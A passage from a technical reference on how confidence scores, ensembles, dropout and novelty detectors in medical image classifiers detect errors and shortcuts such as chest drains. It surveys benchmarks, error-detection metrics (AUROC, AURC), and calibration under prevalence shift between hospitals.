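The same problem appears with real images. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, one of several support devices that the dataset records under a single label. The researchers strengthened the link between effusions and devices by choosing training images so that the two labels matched in 90% of them. Only 5,467 of the 112,100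 training images showed an effusion without a device, and the model usually did worst on this subgroup.

As the system deferred more low-confidence cases, its average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but its accuracy in the worst subgroup rose slightly and then fell.

To judge whether deferral treated subgroups evenly, Jones and colleagues compared it with an imaginary system that accepts the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but picks them at random, regardless of subgroup. In the drain-only example, real deferral removes 180 of the 380 errors, all of them false alarms, so it catches none of the 200 untreated cases. Removing 180 errors at random would catch about 95 of them. On the CheXpert images, real deferral was substantially worse for the worst subgroup than random selection at every cut-off.

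The explanation lies in the distribution of margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence score if it is correct and minus that score if it is wrong. Deferral removes the cases with margins closest to zero. In a subgroup where the model does well, most wrong predictions have margins near zero, so deferral removes a large share of them. In the worst subgroup, the whole distribution is shifted towards negative values, so many errors lie far from zero and many correct predictions lie close to it.

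Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distributions, deferral raises accuracy if the model was right more than half the time before deferring, and lowers it if the model was wrong more than half the time. The model's initial accuracy on the CheXpert subgroup was above 50%, but the theorem does not cover this subgroup because its distribution was skewed.

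Accuracy among accepted cases also doesn't fully measure the benefit of deferral, because it leaves out the patients who are sent to a doctor. The experiment shows that the remaining automatic answers can become less reliable for a subgroup while improving on average, but not that deferral leaves that subgroup worse off than automating every case would.

### When ensembles and dropout respond

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off. Both methods can lower the confidence score when the predictions disagree. A common measure of disagreement is

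disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when the probability is 0.5.

Suppose five networks have all learned the drain shortcut. Each gives an untreated patient a 0.022 probability of a collapsed lung, so the average is also 0.022 and the disagreement is zero. If one of the five had learned to recognise the collapsed lung instead and gave 0.90, the average would rise to 0.20 and the disagreement to 0.50. Confidence in the normal call would drop from 98% to 80%, so a system with a 90% cut-off would defer the case.

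An ensemble can therefore warn of a shortcut if its members have learned different cues. This isn't guaranteed, because networks trained on the same images can all reduce their training error by using the same shortcut. Dropout has a similar limit, because its repeated runs share one set of learned weights. The runs disagree if switching off parts of the network changes the answer, but they may still agree if many features carry the same information about drains. On the CheXpert images, Jones and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout improved accuracy in the worst subgroup even less than the ordinary softmax score did.

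*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) reports both agreement and disagreement in ensembles of three networks. The networks sorted images of handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In some versions of the training data, the colour of the image or of a single pixel revealed the class. The researchers then tested the networks on zeros, which were not in the training data.

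When image colour matched the class in 95% or 100% of the training images, the networks often made conflicting predictions, each with almost complete confidence, so the average prediction would look uncertain. A single coloured pixel had a weaker effect. When it was present in every training image, the networks' predictions began to agree again as training went on. Wimmer and colleagues note that no conflict arises if all the networks learn the same shortcut.

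Unlike the pneumothorax problem, this test had no correct answer for the networks to give, because a zero belongs to none of the three classes. An untreated pneumothorax belongs to a class the networks know, and an image without a drain closely resembles thousands of healthy training images, so disagreement on unfamiliar digits is weak evidence that the networks in an ensemble would disagree on an untreated pneumothorax.

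### When a novelty detector responds

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, tries to recognise images unlike those in the training data. One widely used version, the Mahalanobis score, takes the features from a layer of the network as a list of numbers z and calculates

d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average feature list for a class in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary around that average. The detector calculates d for each class and keeps the smallest value. Differences count for less in directions where the training images vary widely.

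In the invented example, 90% of all images have no drain, so an untreated patient's image looks ordinary in that respect. A novelty detector could respond to an unusual device or an unfamiliar kind of scan, but those are different problems from a missing drain.

The ordinary confidence score may not fall when an image contains an unfamiliar object. For *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks on skin images without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They tested the networks on 478 images that contained these objects and on copies with the objects edited out. The object sometimes made the network more confident, including in a wrong diagnosis. One possible reason is that an unfamiliar object can resemble a pattern the network has linked to a class.

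Softmax, dropout and ensemble scores barely distinguished images with unfamiliar objects from ordinary ones, with AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.56. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.73 to 0.77, but it was generally worse than softmax at separating correct from wrong diagnoses. How unusual an image is doesn't determine how hard it is to diagnose.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also found that filtering by softmax confidence could favour answers that were right for the wrong reason. Among accepted images with an unfamiliar object, filtering raised the share that the network classified correctly only because of the object. These answers count as successes in an error-detection test, even though they would be wrong if the object no longer matched the diagnosis. Applying the Mahalanobis filter before the softmax filter gave more accurate results and let through fewer images with unfamiliar objects, but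 rejected more images.

Novelty detectors also miss some unfamiliar objects more often than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on skin photographs and images of manufactured parts. Most were worse at detecting an unfamiliar ink mark or colour chart when its colour differed from that of the area the classifier was trained to examine. On skin images, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink.

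The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. A likely reason for the effect is that colour already varies widely in the training images, and the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to differences in directions that vary widely.

To check that the classifier's task mattered, Anthony and colleagues placed small squares on chest radiographs and used networks trained to detect an enlarged heart. Hearts look bright on a radiograph, and the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the networks, the score detected dark squares better.

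The less noticeable objects can still reduce accuracy. On the skin images, classification accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower with purple ink than on ordinary images. Surgeons use gentian violet, which is purple, so this could easily happen in a clinic.

### Do shortcuts raise measured confidence?

The invented example assumes perfect calibration. In practice, training on a shortcut can also make a network more confident than it should be. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained pairs of networks to detect pneumothorax in CheXpert images. One network in each pair learned from the original images, and the other learned from copies with an added artificial shortcut that matched the diagnosis in every case. The shortcut was either faint noise across the whole image or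 a small square in a fixed or random position.

Boland and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. They also attached a simple classifier to each of several layers to see how early in the network the confidence appeared. Networks trained with a shortcut were more confident than those trained on clean images. When the shortcut was noise, the extra confidence was already extreme in the earliest layers, but when it was a square, the extra confidence became large only in later layers. The researchers suggest that early layers can detect noise because it is a simple pattern, while a square takes more processing to recognise.

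In the test images, the shortcut was equally common with and without disease, so it gave no reason for extra confidence. The networks still relied on it almost completely. With the noise or the fixed square, sensitivity was 100 percentage points higher for diseased patients whose images fitted the training pattern than for those whose images did not. When the shortcut matched the diagnosis in only 75% of training images, the gap was 20 to 45 points, depending on the type of shortcut. The confidence result comes from networks trained on images where the shortcut always matched the diagnosis. Real shortcuts are rarely that reliable, so the result probably overstates the usual effect.

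Pedersen and colleagues examined calibration on real pneumothorax images with and without drains. They trained simple classifiers on features from MedCLIP, a network trained on chest radiographs and reports. The final classifier was overconfident in both groups but slightly better calibrated for images with drains. Errors in the drain labels make that difference hard to interpret.

### Confidence and sensitivity to rotation

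Another kind of warning sign is how much a network's features change when the image is altered slightly. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated each MIMIC-CXR radiograph by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. A pretrained network, RAD-DINO, turned each version into 768 numbers. The risk score is the sum of the distances between the original's numbers and those of each of the four rotated versions, so it needs no diagnosis labels.

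The researchers found the score's quartile boundaries on a separate set of images, then used them to divide 42,918 test images into four groups. The table shows the results for a pneumothorax classifier built on RAD-DINO. For the first three groups, sensitivity and AUROC come from samples matched to the fourth group's disease prevalence.

| Stability under rotation | Sensitivity | AUROC | Mean confidence, all images | Mean confidence, pneumothorax | Mean confidence, no pneumothorax |
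|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.766 |
| Second | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.827 | 0.787 |
| Third | 0.721 | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Least stable | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.902 |

The least stable quartile had the lowest sensitivity and the highest mean confidence. Shu and colleagues describe this as a failure mode of overconfident but unstable predictions. However, the high mean comes almost entirely from patients without a pneumothorax, about whom the model was usually right. Among patients with a pneumothorax, mean confidence was lower in the least stable quartile than in any other. That average combines detected and missed cases, so the study does not show how confident the model was when it missed a pneumothorax.

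A fixed threshold could explain much of the pattern. The least stable quartile also had the highest AUROC, so the model ranked patients in that quartile well but probably gave most of them low scores. They were about 11 years younger on average than patients in the most stable quartile, so they may have been healthier. Matching disease prevalence across the test samples cannot rule this out, because sensitivity is calculated only among people with the disease.

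The rotation score may still be useful for choosing cases to review. Shu and colleagues suggest accepting stable cases automatically, but the classifier missed about 17% of the pneumothoraces even in the most stable quartile. They did not test the score on shortcuts. A rotated image of an untreated patient still has no drain, so there is little reason to expect the score to reflect the drain's absence.

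### What a single confidence score leaves out

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that the softmax score is, by construction, insensitive to most small changes in a network's features. One network they study describes each image with 768 features and reduces them to this single confidence score. For any given image, changing the features in one particular direction alters the score fastest. A small change in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the score almost unchanged, so two images can differ considerably in their features and receive the same confidence.

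This is true of any single number calculated smoothly from 768 others, even a very good confidence score. It shows that the softmax score discards information, but not that the discarded information would reveal errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and treat the question as empirical.

Their remedy measures how far a new image's features lie from those of training images in the predicted class that the network classified correctly. It first removes the main directions of variation, which the softmax score already reflects, then combines the distance in the remaining directions with that score. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, the combined score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as softmax alone. The tests used pictures of everyday things such as objects and animals, not medical images.

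If the model calls an untreated pneumothorax normal, the method would measure the image's distance from correctly classified healthy chests, most of which also have no drain. It could raise a warning only if the network's features still contained some trace of the collapsed lung, which they would not if the network had learned to detect only drains.

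## How well confidence scores detect errors in tests

Researchers test a confidence score by running a classifier on labelled images and checking whether its wrong predictions have lower scores than its correct ones. Most tests report one of two measures, and the choice of measure can change which score looks best.

### Two measures on ten predictions

The table lists ten invented predictions from one classifier in order of confidence. The last column gives the error rate if the system accepts the prediction in that row and all those above it, and defers the rest.

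| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Correct | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Correct | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Wrong | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.93 | Correct | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | Correct | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.85 | Correct | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Correct | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.70 | Wrong | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.65 | Correct | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 30.0% |

Failure-detection AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. For example, ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident, and those at ranks 3, 8 and 10 are wrong. Pairing each of the seven correct predictions with each of the three errors gives 21 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher score in 2 of the 7 pairs with the error at rank 3, 6 of the 7 with the error at rank 8, and all 7 with the error at rank 10, so the AUROC is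 15/21, or 0.71.

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted cases (the risk) against the share of cases accepted (the coverage). The area under it, AURC, is the average of the last column:

AURC = (risk_1 + risk_2 + … + risk_n) / n

Here risk_k is the error rate among the k most confident predictions. For the ten predictions AURC is 18.7%, and lower is better.

AURC puts more weight on the most confident errors. Moving the error at rank 3 or the error at rank 10 up one place would lower failure-detection AUROC by the same amount, one pair of the 21. AURC would rise by 5.0 percentage points for the error at rank 3 and by 1.1 for the error at rank 10.

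AURC also depends on how many errors the classifier makes. If confidence were assigned at random, the expected error rate would be the same at every coverage, so the expected AURC would equal the classifier's overall error rate. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time and assigns confidence at random would therefore have an AURC of about 10%. This is better than the 18.7% of the classifier in the table, even though that classifier's confidence scores carry information about its errors. If its three errors had received the lowest confidence scores, its AURC would have been 6.5%.

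Bernhardt and colleagues avoid AURC because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its AURC can fall even if its confidence scores are no better at detecting the remaining errors. Bungert and colleagues use AURC because the classifier and its confidence score work as one system in a clinic, where fewer errors are as useful as better detection. Failure-detection AUROC is better for comparing confidence scores on the same classifier. It can mislead when comparing two classifiers, because the worse one may make many extra errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC.

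Shin and Kim report a compromise, the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors. For the ten predictions, the excess is 12.2 points. This only partly corrects for the error rate, because the excess for a useless confidence score still grows as the error rate rises.

### Calibration is a different property

Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation to show that good calibration does not imply good error detection. Two models make identical predictions on 10,000 cases. Each case has a probability x of being predicted correctly, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Model 1's confidence score is x, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. Model 2's confidence score is 0.9 + 0.1x, so it never drops below 90% although the model is right only half the time.

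The expected calibration error was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. Model 2's gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 × (1 − x), which averages 0.45 because x averages 0.5. But both models had the same failure-detection AUROC, 0.82, because they ranked the cases in the same order. The exact value for this set-up is 5/6, or about 0.83. Even Model 1's AUROC is well below 1, because a case with x = 0.7 has a 30% chance of being wrong and the score can't distinguish the wrong cases from the correct ones with the same x.

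Calibration matters for choosing a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.90, Model 2 would accept every case, and a hospital would have to raise its cut-off to 0.99 to accept the same cases that Model 1 accepts at 0.90.

Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides all the raw scores by one constant. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes it as improving calibration without changing the ranking of softmax scores. That is strictly true for a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 0.5. With three or more classes, dividing by the constant can change how some images rank by confidence, because it affects an image with one close rival class differently from an image with several distant ones.

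### The main kinds of score

The softmax score, which is the largest class probability, needs no extra computation. Several variants use all the class probabilities instead, but the results seldom differ much. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of everyday photographs in ten classes, the softmax score and the entropy of the probabilities ranked the test images almost identically.

Laplace and SWAG, two methods related to Monte Carlo dropout, use many plausible sets of weights. Laplace models their distribution as a bell curve around the trained weights, and SWAG estimates it from the path the weights follow during training.

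Ensembles cost more. Three networks take about three times as much computation to train and run as one.

Feature-distance scores include the Mahalanobis score, TrustScore and DUQ. TrustScore divides an image's distance to the nearest training image of any other class by its distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class. If those distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3, and if both are 6, it is 1, which suggests a doubtful case. DUQ uses the image's distance to the centre of each class and requires a specially trained classifier.

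ConfidNet is a confidence network trained to recognise a classifier's errors. It takes the features of an image and estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class, which is known during training but not when the classifier is in use. ConfidNet has to learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it has few examples to learn from if the classifier fits its training images closely.

### Nine scores on six medical datasets

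Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores from these families on six datasets. Three contain 28 × 28 pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs on CT. The other three contain larger images: chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and photographs of the retina that may show diabetic eye disease.

For this comparison, the researchers trained all the models with dropout, whether or not the score used it, because training with dropout can itself change how well a network's softmax score works. Some earlier studies had compared Monte Carlo dropout with the softmax score of a network trained without dropout. The researchers also repeated the training five times and tested most of the scores on two other network designs.

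None of the eight alternatives consistently beat softmax. Ensembles improved classification accuracy (for example, from 90.2% to 92.1% on the CT organs) but were not consistently better at detecting the remaining errors. TrustScore did well on some datasets but significantly worse than softmax on the kidney cells and the chest X-rays, where the features of different classes overlapped more.

Failure-detection AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores were better than chance. But even with a cut-off that deferred 20% of the correct predictions, a high share of errors still went undetected on most datasets. The breast ultrasound result is imprecise because the test set had about 156 images and the softmax classifier made only about 40 errors.

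Later benchmarks mostly agree. Steinmetz and colleagues (2026), whose code is public as *FailCatcher*, tested ten methods on small medical images and external test sets. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites that benchmark and the one by Bernhardt and colleagues as evidence that no score consistently outperforms simple baselines.

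Results on everyday photographs are less consistent. In *ShiftGuard*, feature distance was worse than softmax at ranking errors, and adding it to softmax made the ranking worse. Shin and Kim's combined score matched or beat softmax in nearly all their tests, with the largest gains where softmax had done worst. Their better result may come from removing the variation that softmax already reflects. Neither study used medical images.

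### Damaged images, new sites and unseen diseases

Most of the test images in the Bernhardt benchmark resembled the training images. Bungert and colleagues studied what happens when test images differ from the training images, and took their protocol from an earlier benchmark of general image classifiers by Jaeger and colleagues (2023). Jaeger and colleagues had criticised the field for testing few realistic changes in the data and for judging confidence scores separately from the classifier.

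Bungert and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on four tasks. They damaged images with blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness. They also held back whole hospitals or laboratory batches from training and, in two tasks, types of disease. The table gives the AURC of the ordinary softmax score, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Familiar images | Damaged images | New site or batch | Unseen disease type |
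|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Dermoscopy | 0.544% | 0.913% | 0.799% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69% | 8.18% | Not tested | 12.1% |

The dermoscopy row shows that results on one test can reveal little about results on another. The AURC barely rose on images from a new clinic, but it was about 90 times higher on the two kinds of keratosis that the classifier had never seen. Testing only at new clinics would not have revealed this problem.

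The AURC of 49.3% also illustrates the weakness of this measure, which does not separate poor classification from poor error detection. A classifier can have this AURC if it is wrong on 18% of cases and most confident in its errors, or if it is wrong on 81% and least confident in its errors. A low AURC can also hide a useless confidence score. If one lesion in 50 were malignant, a program that called every lesion benign would miss every cancer, but its AURC would be about 2% even with a useless confidence score.

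No other type of score beat softmax across the whole range of tests. Averaging the softmax score over dropout runs was slightly better overall, for example 22.1% instead of 23.1% on chest X-rays from a new site. On dermoscopy, the results with and without dropout are identical to three digits in every column, so dropout apparently had no effect on that network, and the overall advantage comes from the other three tasks.

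The averages also hide that a method can do well on some images and poorly on others. One trained confidence method outperformed all the others on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital. On chest X-rays, dropout helped when the researchers brightened the images but hurt when they darkened them. A hospital therefore cannot safely choose a score just because it did best elsewhere.

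Many of the confident errors that the researchers examined had an understandable cause. Some malignant lesions from the New York centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and so resembled benign ones. Brightening a photograph could also make a malignant lesion look smoother and more benign. One skin lesion labelled malignant lay so deep among the benign ones that the label may have been wrong, in which case a confidence score could not be expected to flag the prediction as an error.

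### Can a saliency map reveal an error?

Some products show a saliency map beside each prediction, on the assumption that a doctor will notice if the highlighted area is in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps help detect errors automatically. They trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them on other NIH images and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each finding in each image.

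The main confidence score was the decision margin, the distance between the raw score and the operating threshold. Flagged findings, which a network called present, were analyzed separately because errors among them are false alarms rather than missed findings. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The share was highest at the NIH, where the labels came from reports and probably missed some findings that the networks had flagged correctly.

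For flagged findings, the margin had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.646 to 0.685 in five of the six combinations of network and site and 0.607 in the sixth, which is useful but weak. For one network in Hanoi, keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins reduced the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Missed findings were easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.697 to 0.842, because many of them had scores just below the threshold.

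To summarise a saliency map in one number, the researchers divided the share of the highlighting inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. They combined this number with the margin and a check of whether mirroring the image changed the prediction, and fitted the combination on NIH patients. At all three sites, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in failure-detection AUROC.

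In Hanoi, including the map worsened one network's error detection, lowering the AUROC for flags by 0.023. Among NIH flags with similar margins, maps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more common with wrong predictions. In Hanoi they were more common with correct ones, so the rule learned from NIH data treated a sign of a correct prediction as a sign of error. Refitting the rule with local labels did not help with false alarms but helped somewhat with missed findings at the external sites.

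The study is strong evidence against this use of saliency maps. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so a map that highlighted the drain and ignored the collapsed lung would count as well placed. No radiologists used the maps, so the study cannot show whether a person would have noticed the drain.

### Dropout and a warning for an AI agent

The 2026 study most favourable to dropout used it to supplement the ordinary confidence score. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for eight chest findings on 137,593 radiographs from one institution. They ran it 30 times on each test image with dropout switched on and measured the spread of the predictions. Confidence alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the spread raised this to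 0.77. The gain before rounding was 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033).

This is consistent with the benchmarks, because a dropout score can contain a little information that softmax lacks even if, used alone, it detects errors no better than softmax does.

The researchers then gave the classifier's results on 500 cases to an AI agent based on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI language model. For each finding, the agent either accepted the classifier's answer or escalated it, for example by requesting a radiologist's opinion or another scan. The agent received either the raw numbers or a yes-or-no warning of elevated error risk. With dropout included in this information, it escalated 63% of the classifier's errors when it received the raw numbers and 79% when it received the warning.

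The clearest improvement was on unreliable findings, defined as those with above-median spread. The agent accepted a wrong answer on 8.5% of these findings when it had the raw numbers and on 2.7% when it had the warning. The warning also raised the share it escalated from 66% to 84%.

Much of the improvement could come from the agent escalating more findings. It accepted 34% of the unreliable findings when given the raw numbers and 16% when given the warning. Choosing the extra escalations at random would have cut wrong acceptances from 8.5% to about 4.0%, which is more than three quarters of the actual fall. Wrong acceptances fell further than that with the warning, so it also helped the agent choose which findings to escalate.

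Because the agent had dropout results in both cases, the comparison measures the effect of how the information was presented, not the effect of dropout itself. Giving the agent a warning instead of raw numbers raised the share of errors caught by 16 percentage points when both versions included dropout, and by 11 points when both used confidence alone. A newer agent might interpret the raw numbers better, which would reduce the benefit of the warning.

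Uncertainty scores also call for caution in models that give written answers to questions about medical images. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testo and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods of estimating uncertainty on 12 models and found that the methods worked worst where the models were least accurate.

### After the case reaches a doctor

These measures count a deferred error as a success, which assumes that the doctor then gets the case right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption with clinicians who judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which of a model's 135 predictions to withhold, so that an imperfect confidence score would not affect the result. The model's average accuracy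 was 10% on the 28 predictions they could withhold and 91% on the others.

Withholding the model's bad predictions reduced the overall harm from relying on it, but the clinicians missed more disease. A real confidence score would identify bad predictions less accurately, so a good failure-detection AUROC is not enough to show that patients are safer.

### Scoring the shortcut subgroup separately

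Like ordinary AUROC, failure-detection AUROC is an average over subgroups, but weighted by each subgroup's share of the errors. It can therefore be high even when the confidence score never detects one group of errors.

For the invented model that detected only chest drains, the confidence score had an overall value of 0.70 for detecting errors. The model made 180 false alarms on patients with a drain and missed 200 untreated pneumothoraces. Comparing each group of errors separately with the correct predictions gives an excellent 0.96 for the false alarms but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for the missed pneumothoraces, which are the more dangerous errors.

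None of the main results from Bernhardt, Bungert, Chapagai or Hauke and their colleagues is broken down by the presence of a chest drain or another known shortcut. Bungert and colleagues did test unseen types of disease, but an untreated pneumothorax is a familiar disease without the drain that usually appears with it. A score that responds to unfamiliar images might do well in their tests and still fail to flag it.

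The exception is Jones and colleagues' CheXpert experiment, which separately scored patients who had fluid around the lung but no support device. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between fluid and devices, so the effect may differ in size with ordinary training data. But they found the same tendency in four other datasets, two of photographs and two of text. The most extreme case was a hair-colour classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which few blond people were men. It was wrong about most blond men, and its accuracy on them fell further as the system deferred more of its least confident predictions, which means its more confident answers about them were less likely to be right.

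Researchers could run a similar test on real chest X-rays without collecting new images. The NEATX collection already has drain labels for 3,543 NIH radiographs with a pneumothorax, and Bungert and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues both used NIH data. The test would compare classifiers' confidence scores for missed pneumothoraces with and without a drain. Classifiers trained on any of those radiographs would first have to be retrained without them.

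## Why confidence scores drift at a new hospital

A model's predictions made with 90% confidence can be correct 90% of the time at one hospital and 45% of the time at another, while its AUROC stays the same. A fixed operating threshold can fail in a similar way. When Chapagai and colleagues applied thresholds chosen on NIH images to images from Stanford, one network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. Their other network's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% at the NIH to 70.0% at Stanford.

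### What changes between hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) names several kinds of differences between hospitals. A disease can be more common at one hospital than at another (prevalence shift), scanners or imaging protocols can differ (acquisition shift), patients can differ in age or sex (population shift), and the same disease can affect the body differently (manifestation shift).

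| What changes | Ranking (AUROC) | Probabilities | Results at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Unchanged | Too high where the disease is rarer, too low where it is more common | Same sensitivity and specificity, different positive predictive value |
| Scanner, software or protocol | May hold or fall | Often all move up or down | Sensitivity and specificity change, often in opposite directions |
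| Patients or forms of disease | Depends on the new mix | Wrong by different amounts in different subgroups | Sensitivity and specificity change unevenly |

A change in prevalence alone does not change AUROC, sensitivity or specificity, because it alters the proportion of patients who have the disease but not how the images of diseased or healthy patients look.

A new mix of patients can change the AUROC even if the model performs as before on every kind of patient. The CheXNet reproduction had an AUROC of 0.94 for drained pneumothoraces and 0.77 for undrained ones. If the share of drained cases fell from 63% to 20% and the healthy comparison images stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.80.

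### Correcting for prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, a simple formula corrects the probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which for a yes-or-no classifier is the raw score before the sigmoid. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after seeing an image are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the strength of the image's evidence. If the evidence has the same strength at both hospitals, only the starting odds differ, so

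new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old))

where π_old and π_new are the two prevalences. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of Indiana images had a pneumonia label. The log-odds of these prevalences are −0.65 and −4.60, a difference of −3.94. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, which becomes −3.94, or a probability of about 0.02. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.15.

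The formula assumes that images within each class look the same at both hospitals, as Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) state explicitly in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. The assumption fails under what *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls conditional shift, for example when tumours look different on another scanner. It is also doubtful for Mount Sinai and Indiana, because Mount Sinai has sicker patients and looser labels. The figure of 0.02 therefore illustrates the arithmetic but is not a reliable estimate for an Indiana patient.

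The old probabilities must also be well calibrated, but Alexandari and colleagues note that those of modern neural networks are not. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves any existing error unchanged in log-odds. Suppose the model gives a Mount Sinai patient 0.50 when the true probability is 0.73. After the correction, a patient with the same image in Indiana would get 0.019 when the true probability is 0.050.

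The invented model for collapsed lungs from the start of this reference was perfectly calibrated where 10% of patients had the condition. The next table shows what happens to its confidence scores at a clinic where 1% have it. The clinic has 10,000 patients, and the kinds of image within each class are unchanged.

| Model's probability | Patients | Collapsed lung | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
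| 0.90 | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 32 | 26.7% |
| 0.20 | 1,080 | 24 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 8,720 | 8 | 0.09% |

The AUROC is still 0.94. But if the clinic accepts every prediction with at least 90% confidence, it accepts 80 predictions of a collapsed lung, of which 44 are wrong. The formula fixes this problem by turning each of the model's probabilities into exactly the observed frequency. It does not help the eight patients in the bottom row who have a collapsed lung. The model classified them as normal with 99% confidence, and a correct adjustment raises that confidence to 99.9%.

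### Measuring and repairing calibration

The expected calibration error for this table is only 0.037 because 87% of the patients are in the bottom row, where the model's probability is less than one percentage point off. The calibration error can be small even when there is a 45-point gap among the patients the model most confidently labels positive.

Two other measures show the kind of error. Statisticians fit the line

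observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope, b, is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low. The calibration intercept, a, is usually measured with the slope fixed at 1. It is negative when the probabilities are too high overall and positive when they are too low. In the invented clinic, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −2.40, which is the shift in log-odds from 10% to 1% prevalence.

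Temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one constant T, can correct the slope. With T = 2, a raw score of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Temperature scaling cannot correct the intercept, because a raw score of 0 stays at 0 for any T, so its probability stays at 0.5 even if it should be 0.02. Correcting the intercept requires adding a constant c, which changes the raw score z to z/T + c.

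*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) compared these repairs on 30 medical tasks, including X-rays and photographs of the retina. The researchers resampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, even with temperature scaling. Adding a constant and weighting the calibration images by the expected prevalence kept the error close to zero, even when the prevalence estimates were slightly off. On the 24 yes-or-no tasks, recalibration reduced wrong decisions by a quarter on average.

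This was a favourable test, because resampling one dataset doesn't change what the images in each class look like. Recalibration is rare in practice. Godau and colleagues found 53 recent papers that used these datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned it.

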